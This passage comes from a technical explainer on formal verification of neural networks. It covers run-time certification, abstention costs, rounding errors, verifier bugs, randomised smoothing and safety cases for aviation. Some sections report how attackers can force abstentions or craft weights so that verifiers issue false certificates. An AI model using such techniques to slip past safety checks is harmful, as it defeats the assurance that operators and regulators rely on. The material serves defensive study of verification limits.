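The analyst can also look for a smaller region in which the verifier succeeds. Suppose the proof fails at ε = 8/255. The analyst halves the distance and gets a proof at 4/255. The proof then fails at 6/255 and succeeds at 5/255. An attack finds nothing within 8/255 but succeeds at 10/255. The nearest image with a different label is therefore more than 5/255 and at most 10/255 away, which leaves the alarm at 8/255 unresolved.

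Smaller regions are much easier to verify, as DeepZ's results showed. Lorenz and colleagues used ordinary training to produce a separate digit classifier for each radius. Their verifier proved 3.5% of predictions robust at a radius of 0.05 and 97.2% at 0.01.

Each of these proofs is sound, but those at a smaller radius establish a weaker property. If an engineer chose a radius of 0.05 because camera noise can change a pixel by that much, a proof at 0.01 does not cover all of the noise.

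When the inputs have a physical meaning, the analyst may be able to remove only the part of the input region that causes the alarm. For a collision-avoidance network, this could be a combination of speeds that no aircraft can reach. The proof then depends on that fact, just as Astrée's proof depended on the sensor ranges that Airbus supplied.

### Recording the case as unresolved

If none of this works, the analyst should record the case as unresolved and count it as unproved. Leaving it out would make the network look better than the evidence supports. In the earlier example, the verifier proved 600 of 800 images robust and left 70 unresolved. The proved share is 75%, but dropping the unresolved cases would raise it to 82%.

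A useful record includes the region, the verifier and its settings, the time limit, the best guaranteed lead and the smallest lead that any attack found. If the guaranteed lead is −0.4 and the smallest lead found is 0.3, the true minimum lies somewhere between them. A slightly better verifier might succeed if the guaranteed lead is −0.01, but if it is −40, more computation of the same kind would probably not help.

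### Verifying each input at run time

A deployed system receives inputs that nobody verified in advance. It can run a verifier on each input as it arrives and give the network's answer only if the verifier proves local robustness. Otherwise, the verifier raises an alarm and the system abstains.

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* explains what this guarantees. Suppose somebody altered a photograph by at most ε before it reached the system. The original then lies within ε of the photograph received, inside the region that the verifier checked, so the alteration did not change the network's answer. The answer can still be wrong, because the network may misclassify both photographs.

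The verifier has to keep up with the inputs. According to the same paper, leading verifiers in 2021 needed as much as five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on a small, adversarially trained network.

### GloRo networks

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made the check almost free by building it into the network. Their GloRo networks use a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that changing the input by a distance d changes a score by at most K × d. Let label j have the highest score, yⱼ. The network computes one extra output:

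y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε among the other labels i.

This allows for the worst case, in which the rival's score rises and the winner's falls, each as fast as it can. If y⊥ is less than yⱼ, no change of size ε can alter the answer, so the network gives it; otherwise the network abstains.

Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3.2, and both have K = 2. With ε = 0.3, the extra output is 3.2 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.4, so the network answers. With ε = 0.5, it is 5.2, so the network abstains. This abstention may be a false alarm, because the two scores may not be able to change that fast in opposite directions at once. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds the difference between the scores directly. If the difference can change by at most 3 per unit of distance, the extra output is 3.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.7, and the network answers.

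Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, and K is the product of these factors. K has to be computed only once, because it applies to every input. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with about 42 minutes for an older method.

The product of the layers' maximum stretch factors can be far too large a bound for the whole network. Suppose one layer triples the first of two coordinates and the next layer triples the second. Each layer can stretch a distance by a factor of up to 3, so the product is 9, but together they stretch every distance by a factor of exactly 3. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) warns that a loose bound of this kind can lead a GloRo network to reject more inputs than necessary.

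Training reduces this problem. Leino and colleagues count an abstention as a wrong answer on every training image, which pushes the network towards a smaller K. The computed bound was over ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 15.8 for their GloRo network, whose true value was at least 11.0. The GloRo network classified 77.0% of the test images correctly, kept the right label under attack on 69.2%, and certified 58.4%, so false alarms on correctly classified images made up at most 10.8% of the test set.

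The speed is useful only if K really is an upper bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found faults in the original GloRo code. For a network they built to expose one of these faults, the code reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust, but attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

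They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it certifies only robust outputs, provided that the network itself computes in exact arithmetic. Finding K took 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each output then took about 8 milliseconds to check. On the same networks, the proved code certified almost as many images as the original code, with a difference of at most 0.3 percentage points.

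### How many answers does the system withhold?

The results of Tobler and colleagues show how often such a system would abstain:

| Images | ε (ℓ₂ distance) | Accuracy if it always answered | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 0.34% | 4.26% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 4.11% | 16.35% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 10.17% | 53.88% |

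On the photographs, 22% of the answers given are wrong, even though every one is proved robust. Abstaining still helps, because without it 42% would be wrong.

A better verifier would remove only some of the abstentions. On the digits, the verifier abstained on 426 of 10,000 images. Attacks found a real violation near 254 of these, so even a perfect verifier would abstain on at least those 254. At most 172 of the abstentions were false alarms.

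However, the network had the right label for about 300 of the 426. For at least 128 of those, the alarm was true, but the system withheld a correct answer about an image that nobody had altered. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, argue that every run-time check of local robustness, even a complete one, is over-cautious in this way. An input can have the right label and still lie within ε of an input with a different label.

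An abstention also doesn't reveal whether anybody tampered with the input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues, in *Position*, list this "paradox of detection without distinction" among the obstacles to using certified robustness in practice.

### Who handles the abstentions?

Suppose a system receives one million inputs a day and abstains on 2% of them. Even the digit classifier in the table abstains more than twice as often. The system sends 20,000 inputs a day to a fallback, which is whatever it does when it has no certified answer. If people handle these inputs and need 30 seconds for each, the work takes 167 hours a day, which requires about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. They may also start to neglect the queue, as programmers do when an analyser raises too many false alarms.

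Lorenz and colleagues give a simple formula for the average cost of an input:

cost of the model + abstention rate × cost of the fallback.

If the model takes 5 milliseconds per input and a person takes 5 seconds, a 2% abstention rate gives an average of 5 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 105 milliseconds per input. The human fallback accounts for about 95% of that time.

An automatic fallback, such as a simpler model or a set of fixed rules, costs less but usually gives worse answers. Suppose the main model is right 98% of the time when it answers and the fallback is right 80% of the time. The whole system is right 97.6% of the time if the main model abstains on 2% of inputs, but only 81.8% if it abstains on 90%. If it is safe, a system can also not proceed, for example by refusing a login or stopping a vehicle.

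Another option is to pass the input to a slower, more precise verifier. If this verifier proves robustness for the same network, the guarantee is unchanged. Passing the input to a second certified network is riskier. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that the usual way of certifying such a combination is unsound. Suppose the first network fails to certify an input and the second certifies it as "cat". The first network might still certify a nearby input as "dog", so the combined system's answer can change within the region where the second network's answer cannot.

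### Abstentions as a way to disable a system

An attacker can choose inputs that make a system abstain. Leino, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this against leading certified defences, using only changes within the permitted distance. The attacker can make the system reject inputs it would otherwise have classified correctly, but cannot force a wrong answer. False alarms therefore threaten the system's availability as well as adding to its costs. The abstention rate on ordinary test data does not limit how often an attacker can cause false alarms.

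Lorenz and colleagues found that three defences designed for attacks that cause wrong answers did little against attacks that cause abstentions. They call for new defences against forced abstentions, and for guarantees that limit how often anyone can force a system to abstain. They advise designers to build a fallback that can handle every input until such guarantees exist. In the example above, a fallback staffed for 20,000 inputs a day could face 50 times as many.

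## What is lost when soundness is weakened?

Users of sound verifiers accept false alarms because a proof should hold for every input in the region. Most verifiers do not quite guarantee this for a network running on a real computer. Some developers also give up soundness on purpose so that their methods can handle much larger networks.

### When the computer rounds

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so it does not quite compute the real-valued function that most verifiers analyse. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. The order of a sum can therefore change its result, as Szász and colleagues illustrate:

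- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1

Precision matters too. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

A node in a network may add up hundreds of products. The order in which it adds them depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the system handles at once, and the people running the verifier may know none of these.

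Careful verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this guarantees only that the bounds contain the result in real arithmetic. For example, a verifier that computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 needs no rounding, so it gets the interval [1, 1] and proves that the result is at least 0.5. A deployed copy that computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ outputs 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. If the verifier had used that order, it would have got [0, 2], which contains both results. Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis bounds the deployed result when both use the same order of operations, but that there is no such guarantee when the order is unknown or varies.

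They also built networks that behave normally on some computers and badly on others. One network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. They tested eight verifiers, including DeepPoly, DeepZ and β-CROWN, and each missed the bad behaviour in at least two of the networks.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit a verified network without tampering with it. They took ordinary trained classifiers and looked for images that a complete verifier could only just prove robust. For some of these images, they found another image inside the supposedly safe region that the running network classified differently. They did this for several standard implementations of the same layer, each with its own rounding errors.

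### Does rounding matter in ordinary use?

Ordinary use may be much safer than the worst cases that attackers look for. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had proved correct for networks that compute in exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates for all three of its networks, but only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search through ordinary image files found none.

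Rounding errors can produce a false certificate only if they exceed the slack in the certifier's bound plus the margin by which the image passed. The slack that causes false alarms therefore also keeps small rounding errors from producing false certificates.

This protection disappears if somebody chooses the weights maliciously. Murray altered the digit network so that its rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while its behaviour in real arithmetic hardly changed. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search found at least 24 of those certificates to be false. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for a similarly altered clothing network and 370 (7.9%) for the photograph network. Rounding is therefore a greater concern for a company that verifies a network from an untrusted supplier than for a company that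 trained its own.

Murray's remedy is to add an allowance for rounding to the check. In the earlier GloRo example, the top score led by 1.8 and a permitted change to the input could reduce this lead by at most 1.5, leaving at least 0.3. If the allowance is 0.01, the certifier can still approve the answer. If it is 0.4, the certifier has to abstain, perhaps needlessly.

Accounting soundly for rounding errors can therefore add false alarms. Murray's method lost few certificates except on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates. GPUPoly's allowance for rounding is much more pessimistic. With 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks that Murray tried. Murray's method is so far limited to fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU.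 A proof assistant has checked the method's theory, but not the program that applies it.

### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier is also a complicated program with bugs of its own. These bugs are hard to detect, because when one tool reports a proof of a difficult property and nobody can find a counterexample, the proof may still be wrong.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* by planting counterexamples in 26 small networks. They trained the networks to misclassify chosen points near the edges of the input regions and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the 206 planted points that these attacks missed. Each of these points is a known counterexample, so a tool that reports its region as robust is wrong.

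The competition winner α,β-CROWN gave 10 false proofs when it split on the states of neurons and 7 when it split on inputs. NeuralSAT gave 10 and 4, respectively. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, including 19 on two vision transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could handle those two networks.

Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use. Some image networks have a layer that averages small patches of the previous layer. The library calculated bounds as if these patches always sat side by side, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, when they overlapped. Its developers have since fixed the error. Two tools that share a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect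 the way it communicates with an external solver.

### Wrong verdicts in the competition

The organisers of the annual competition detect false proofs mainly through counterexamples that other tools find. In 2025 they found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample counts only if the network's output violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run it. The second allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

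| Tool | Wrong verdicts, exact rule | Wrong verdicts, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

The tolerance added 433 wrong verdicts and reduced the tools' counts of accepted proofs by the same number, so whether those 433 proofs counted as correct depended on a difference of a millionth in the output. The exact rule can miss a violation that would occur on other hardware, and the tolerance can count a violation that does not occur on any hardware. Both columns may also include tools that reported a violation without supplying a counterexample.

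The 2026 rules do not penalise a proof for such borderline counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues still list 94 wrong verdicts for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, a new and unfinished tool, had 955, though many of these may be cases where a counterexample was missing. The runner-up, vibecheck, is not on the list.

The competition also includes some problems where the organisers know in advance whether the property holds. They make these by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness.

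### What it costs to restore soundness

One way to deal with rounding is to make every deployed copy perform its operations in a fixed order that the verifier can follow. *TAO* (2025) notes that this is possible but slows the network and takes considerable engineering work. Without a fixed order, the verifier would have to allow for every possible one, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard. Running the network in fixed-point arithmetic instead makes rounding errors easier to bound, but storing the weights with fewer digits can lower accuracy.

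Engineers could also verify the network's C code directly, as they do with flight-control software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that this can catch but that a verifier assuming real arithmetic would miss. The activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 when x is about 0.000003 larger.

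Eight general software verifiers each had up to 15 minutes per problem on a set of 912 problems of this kind. On average, they gave the right answer on 11% of problems, the wrong answer on 3%, and no answer on the rest. They solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but only 3% of those about one group of trained control networks and none about another. Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 reported a bug that did not exist and 10 missed a real bug. The tool ESBMC solved 162 problems with no wrong answers. A 2025 version solved 231 but got 10 wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no wrong answers.

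To guard against bugs, a verifier can write out its proof for a small, separate program to check. For the earlier proof that z ≤ 2.5, the checker would confirm that the three cases cover every input and that the inequalities in each case give a bound below 2.5. The check would not depend on how the verifier found the inequalities, so a faulty library could waste time but not make the checker accept a false proof.

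The proof grows with the number of cases, which already reached 59,049 for ten copies of that network. Zhou and colleagues add that each existing proof-producing tool is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot test others. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof does not cover rounding unless the statement it proves includes the arithmetic used by the deployed network.

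### Randomised smoothing

Some researchers deliberately give up strict soundness, as the makers of soundy code analysers do. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with one that runs the original on many randomly noised copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The method doesn't analyse the layers, so it works on any network that can run fast enough.

Each noisy copy of a photograph adds to every pixel a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the original network classifies a share p of these copies as "cat". If somebody alters the photograph slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. The old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the share classified as "cat" cannot fall very fast.

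Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the fastest possible fall in 2019. It occurs when a flat boundary separates the "cat" answers from the rest and the change moves the photograph straight towards it. If Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and p = Φ(z), a change of ℓ₂ size d lowers the share to Φ(z − d/σ) at worst. This stays above one half, so "cat" remains the most common answer, as long as

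d < σz.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, z is about 2.33, and the answer is safe against any change smaller than 0.58.

The theorem is exact, but p is unknown and the system must estimate it by sampling. If the classifier labels all of 100,000 noisy copies "cat", then p is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, which makes z about 3.8 and the safe distance about 0.95. Extending this distance to 1.25 would take about 24 million copies, all labeled "cat". More noise also extends the distance, but it usually makes the classifier less accurate.

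A certificate of this kind can be false if the sample is unusual. At 99.9% confidence, a system that certifies a million images a day could issue up to 1,000 false certificates daily on average. An attacker cannot raise this rate by choosing the image if the system draws fresh noise that the attacker can't predict. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it.

### Clean samples and the rule of three

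A simpler approach is to run the network on random inputs and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent samples contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three lets a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 independent samples state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure among the 3,000 would raise that limit to about 0.16%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million samples with no failures.

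The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network. A test of 3,000 samples takes 3,000 runs, whether the model has a trillion parameters or is one of the 300-ReLU networks of ACAS Xu. The samples must be new and come from the distribution in which the system will operate. If developers retrain the network to fix a failure found in testing, they can't reuse the same samples as evidence about the new version.

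Conformal prediction uses samples to bound the output itself. Suppose a tester draws 999 random images from a region, and the correct label's smallest lead over any other label is 0.2. The lead for the next random image is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is below 0.2 is at most 1 in 1,000. The verifier NNV has a conformal prediction mode for networks too large for its other methods. Kaulen and colleagues note that this mode's guarantees are only probabilistic.

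### Bounds for language models

A language model chooses each token at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a search finds two harmful answers with probabilities 0.0003 and 0.0001, the total probability of harm is at least 0.0004, whatever the rest of the tree contains. If the opening of an answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the search can add the probability of all of them at once.

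The tree is far too large to search at random, so Nazeri and colleagues compared the model's internal values on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm, and the search favours likely branches whose internal values point that way. Poor guidance lowers the bound but keeps it valid, as a badly chosen slope does in α-CROWN.

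The tests covered small open models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with a limit of 1,000 tokens per test. In the tests below, the model sampled each token from its ten most likely options at a temperature of 1, the standard randomness setting.

| Model | Subject of the prompt | Proved lower bound | Statistical upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | an explosive, for authorised use | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |
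| Llama 3.2 3B | an explosive, for a bomb | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | robbing a bank | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.2% |

Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero in every case. The upper bounds come from such samples, and they are high because 1,000 tokens yield only about 12 complete answers for Phi-4 and 70 for the second row. They are also slightly higher than the rule of three's 3/n, because the researchers used a two-sided interval, which gives about 3.7/n after n answers with none harmful.

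Only the lower bound is sound, and it can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. In the second row, ten million uses of the prompt would produce at least about four harmful answers on average, but the true rate could be 100,000 times higher. The result also depends on what counts as harmful. In the first three tests, a program counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so it could flag a harmless answer that mentioned one or miss a dangerous answer that avoided them all.

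### Random inputs and chosen inputs

The network with a narrow dip from the previous section shows what sampling can miss. It breaks its property only when x is between 0.5005 and 0.5015, which is 0.1% of the inputs. If x is uniformly random, 3,000 samples will all miss the dip about 5% of the time, which is the risk that the rule of three allows. A tester could then correctly report a failure rate of at most 0.1%, but an attacker who can choose x can make the network fail every time.

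The distribution can also change without an attacker. If a new use made inputs in the dip 50 times as common, the failure rate would rise to 5% even though the network had not changed. A sound proof does not depend on how often each input occurs.

Sampling has an advantage over local robustness proofs when nobody is choosing the inputs maliciously. A proof covers only the region around a checked image, while a sample from real use with no failures supports a claim about how often the network fails on new photographs. Sampling also avoids false alarms from loose bounds, because the tester observes the network's real outputs. Someone who needs a failure rate below 0.1% in ordinary use may therefore learn more from 3,000 samples with no failures than from 3,000 robustness proofs.

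False proofs caused by bugs or rounding are harder to manage than sampling error because they have no stated error rate. A tester can reduce the risk of an unlucky sample by drawing more inputs, but running a faulty verifier again may only produce the same false proof.

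## Can a partly verified network support a safety case?

Before an airline can use a neural network to avoid collisions or schedule repairs, the developer has to persuade a regulator that the system is safe enough. Developers often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer usually has proofs for some inputs, perhaps a few counterexamples, and unknown verdicts for the rest. Whether this evidence is enough depends on how often the inputs without proofs occur and what the system does with them.

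### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this system will not cause a collision". The argument divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For a collision-avoidance network, these might be:

- Aircraft stay apart if the network's advice meets certain requirements.
- The network meets those requirements.
- The copy on the aircraft behaves like the copy that the developer verified.
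- The sensors measure the other aircraft accurately enough.

A verifier's output is evidence for the second claim. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* describes formal verification as "irrefutable evidence" that a model satisfies formally specified properties derived from its requirements. The developer still needs other evidence, such as simulations and hazard analysis, that the requirements are right and the formal properties express them correctly.

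A counterexample refutes the second claim, so the developer has to retrain the network, restrict its use, or show that the input cannot occur. An unknown verdict leaves the claim unsupported for some inputs but doesn't show a fault, so the developer can fill the gap with a better verifier, tests, or another system that takes over on those inputs.

### From proved regions to a failure probability

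The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. Suppose an input drawn from it lands in a proved region with probability 1 − q, and that a proof there implies safe behaviour. Every failure must then occur on an unproved input, so

P(failure) ≤ q.

This bound counts every unproved input as a failure, even though many of the alarms may be false. With q = 0.02, the system could fail on up to 2% of its inputs, which is far too many for most safety-critical uses.

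The bound improves if the system hands unproved inputs to a fallback, as in the abstaining systems described earlier. If the fallback fails on a share f of the inputs it receives, then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − q) × 0 + q × f = qf.

With q = 0.02 and f = 0.001, this gives 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 inputs.

The network can also serve as its own fallback if tests show that it rarely fails on unproved inputs. By the rule of three, 3,000 unproved inputs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that f is below about 0.001. Since only 2% of inputs are unproved, the tester would have to collect about 150,000 inputs to find that many. Without proofs, it would also take about 150,000 failure-free tests to establish an overall failure rate of 0.00002. The proofs save labour because somebody has to work out the correct behaviour for only 3,000 of the inputs.

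### Failures per input and per flight hour

Aviation rules set limits per flight hour, not per input. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for large aeroplanes sets stricter limits for more severe failures. The table shows how small q must be to meet each limit when f = 0.001.

| Severity of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Largest q with one input per hour | Largest q with one input per second |
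|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At one input per second, a system handles 3,600 inputs an hour. A failure rate of 0.00002 per input then allows an average of 0.072 failures an hour, or about one every 14 hours. That rate is 7,200 times the limit for major failures. If the system runs only once per landing and the average flight lasts two hours, the same failure rate per input comes to 0.00001 per flight hour, which just meets the limit.

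Multiplying by 3,600 probably overstates the danger. Inputs one second apart are usually similar, so failures tend to cluster, and wrong advice may do no harm if the system corrects it a second later. But a developer who wants to use this argument in a safety case has to analyse whole encounters instead of single inputs.

The limits also apply to failures of aircraft systems, and authorities do not normally accept a failure probability for the software inside them. Instead, they require more thorough development and checking of software whose faults would do more harm. The comparison therefore indicates the scale of the problem, but a developer could not get a network approved just by calculating qf.

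### What the bound assumes

q depends on the profile. If bad weather makes unproved inputs ten times as common, q rises from 0.02 to 0.2 and the bound rises to 0.0002, although every proof is still valid. The developer also has to estimate q from a sample. If 20 of 1,000 recorded inputs are unproved, the true share could be close to 3%. In *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, a talk on work at Airbus, Ducoffe (2022) says that certification authorities want the assumed range of operating conditions to be wider than the real one, and that one network may serve several kinds of operation. A single estimate of q may not fit all of them.

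The bound also requires that a proof imply safe behaviour, and a proof of local robustness does not. In the experiments by Tobler and colleagues, the digit classifier abstained on 4.26% of images and gave a wrong answer, proved robust, on another 0.34%. With a fallback that fails on 0.1% of the images it receives, the total failure rate would be

0.34% + 4.26% × 0.001 ≈ 0.344%.

Almost all of the remaining failures would come from images with a proof. A better verifier would reduce abstentions but would not correct any of these answers.

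At run time, the system has to recognise which inputs are unproved. If the proofs cover a fixed list of boxes, it only has to check whether the input lies in one of them. But a sensor error could make an input appear to lie in a proved box when the true speed or distance is outside it. False proofs caused by rounding or bugs also add to the failure rate. If a share b of inputs has a false proof, the bound becomes b + qf. With b = 0.0001, this is 0.00012, six times the original figure.

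Finally, f has to be the fallback's failure rate on the inputs it receives. Suppose the fallback fails on 0.1% of ordinary inputs in tests. If the inputs that are hard for the verifier are also hard for the fallback, all of those failures could be among the unproved 2%. The fallback would then fail on 5% of the inputs it receives, and the whole system would fail on 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of all inputs, which is no better than using the fallback alone.

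### Do proofs around test images cover anything?

Critics of local robustness object that the proved regions make up a negligible part of the input space. The arithmetic supports them. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255, the region around it is a box with sides of at most 16/255, so it fills at most

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴

of the space. Proofs for all 10,000 test images would cover at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of it.

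A safety case needs the probability that a new input lands in a proved region. Volume doesn't measure this, because almost all of the input space consists of images that look like random noise and that no camera will produce. For photographs, the probability is likely also close to zero, since a new photograph will hardly ever match a test photograph to within 8/255 at every pixel. A developer who used only those regions would have a q of almost 1.

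Verifying each input at run time avoids this problem because the proved region then surrounds the input itself, but the network's answer may still be wrong.

The test images can also serve as a random sample. At ε = 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.8%. If future photographs come from the same distribution as the 10,000 test images, the network will be both correct and provably robust on 35.8% of them, give or take one percentage point. This statistical estimate applies to photographs outside all the regions checked, but it offers no guarantee for any particular one.

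### Reliability models

Zhao, Dong, Huang and colleagues turned this statistical approach into a reliability model for classifiers, and built templates for safety arguments around it. They divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same label. The probability of a wrong answer is then

Σ (probability that an input lands in the cell) × (share of the cell that the network gets wrong).

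The operational profile supplies the first factor, and an evaluation of robustness within the cell supplies the second. The bound P(failure) ≤ q is what this formula gives if the share is 0 for proved cells and 1 for all others. Evidence from tests can replace some of the ones:

| Cells | Probability of landing there | Share assumed wrong | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
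| Tested | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.000015 |
| No evidence | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.005015 |

In this example, testing three-quarters of the unproved inputs lowers the bound from 0.02 to about 0.005. Nearly all of the remaining 0.005 comes from cells with no evidence, so more tests in the cells already covered would barely lower it.

Zhao, Dong and colleagues tried the model on standard datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles. Its main difficulty is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does when a verifier splits input ranges. For images, they therefore had to estimate the profile in a compressed representation with far fewer dimensions, so the result depends on how well that representation reflects the real inputs.

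Networks with only a few inputs avoid much of this difficulty because a verifier can cover the whole operating range. The best-known examples come from aviation.

### Collision avoidance

Ladner and colleagues report that three tools again settled all 186 problems for the ACAS Xu networks in 2026. The tools proved 139 and found a real violation in each of the other 47. The developer of a safety case would have to find out whether each violation could contribute to a collision.

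Engineers can now run such checks in commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to do this in a 2026 release of MATLAB, using the same "clear of conflict" property that *Reluplex* checked.

Ducoffe's talk shows how to divide the work between a fast, incomplete verifier and a slower, complete one. The test divided the space of three ACAS Xu network inputs into 304,000 boxes. On three differently trained networks, the incomplete verifier proved local robustness for 70% to 84% of the boxes in 7 to 15 minutes. The complete verifier needed between 4 hours 20 minutes and 198 hours. The developer could run the complete verifier only on the boxes that the incomplete one could not prove, starting with the most common encounters. The share of unproved boxes, 16% to 30%, differs from q because some boxes describe encounters that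 almost never happen.

Even a full set of such proofs would not show that the aircraft stay apart, because that depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft respond. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) combines a verifier with reachability analysis. The verifier finds every advisory the network could give in a set of situations, and the reachability analysis calculates every position the aircraft could reach next. These steps repeat until the encounter ends. If no possible path leads to a collision, the system is safe under the stated assumptions.

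Julian proved this for networks modelled on ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. Some of the networks gave only horizontal advice and others only vertical. The proofs assume limits on how the aircraft can move, and relaxing those limits could lead to unsafe encounters. Julian restored the guarantee by adjusting the network's advice at run time or by making the network more likely to alert. The second remedy probably gives pilots more unnecessary alerts.

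This method can also raise false alarms. If the verifier's over-approximation includes an advisory that the network never gives, the analysis will cover paths the aircraft would never take, and some of those may end in a collision.

### Braking distance

Airbus has studied networks that estimate how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. Engineers already have a detailed reference model validated by the authorities, but it is too slow and takes too much memory to run on board. The network is a smaller substitute, called a surrogate. An underestimate could lead the crew to land on a runway that is too short, so the safety property is that the network never gives a shorter distance than the reference model.

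Ducoffe describes a statistical method and a formal one. The statistical method raises all the network's estimates by a fixed amount, chosen to remove the under-estimates in a calibration set of 181,000 examples. Before the shift, networks under-estimated the distance in more than half of the test cases. Afterwards, the measured rate was at most 10⁻⁵, and the proved limit was 4 × 10⁻⁴. This limit is looser than the rule of three would give because its risk of being wrong is one in a billion instead of 5%, and because it holds for every possible shift at once. The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the examples.

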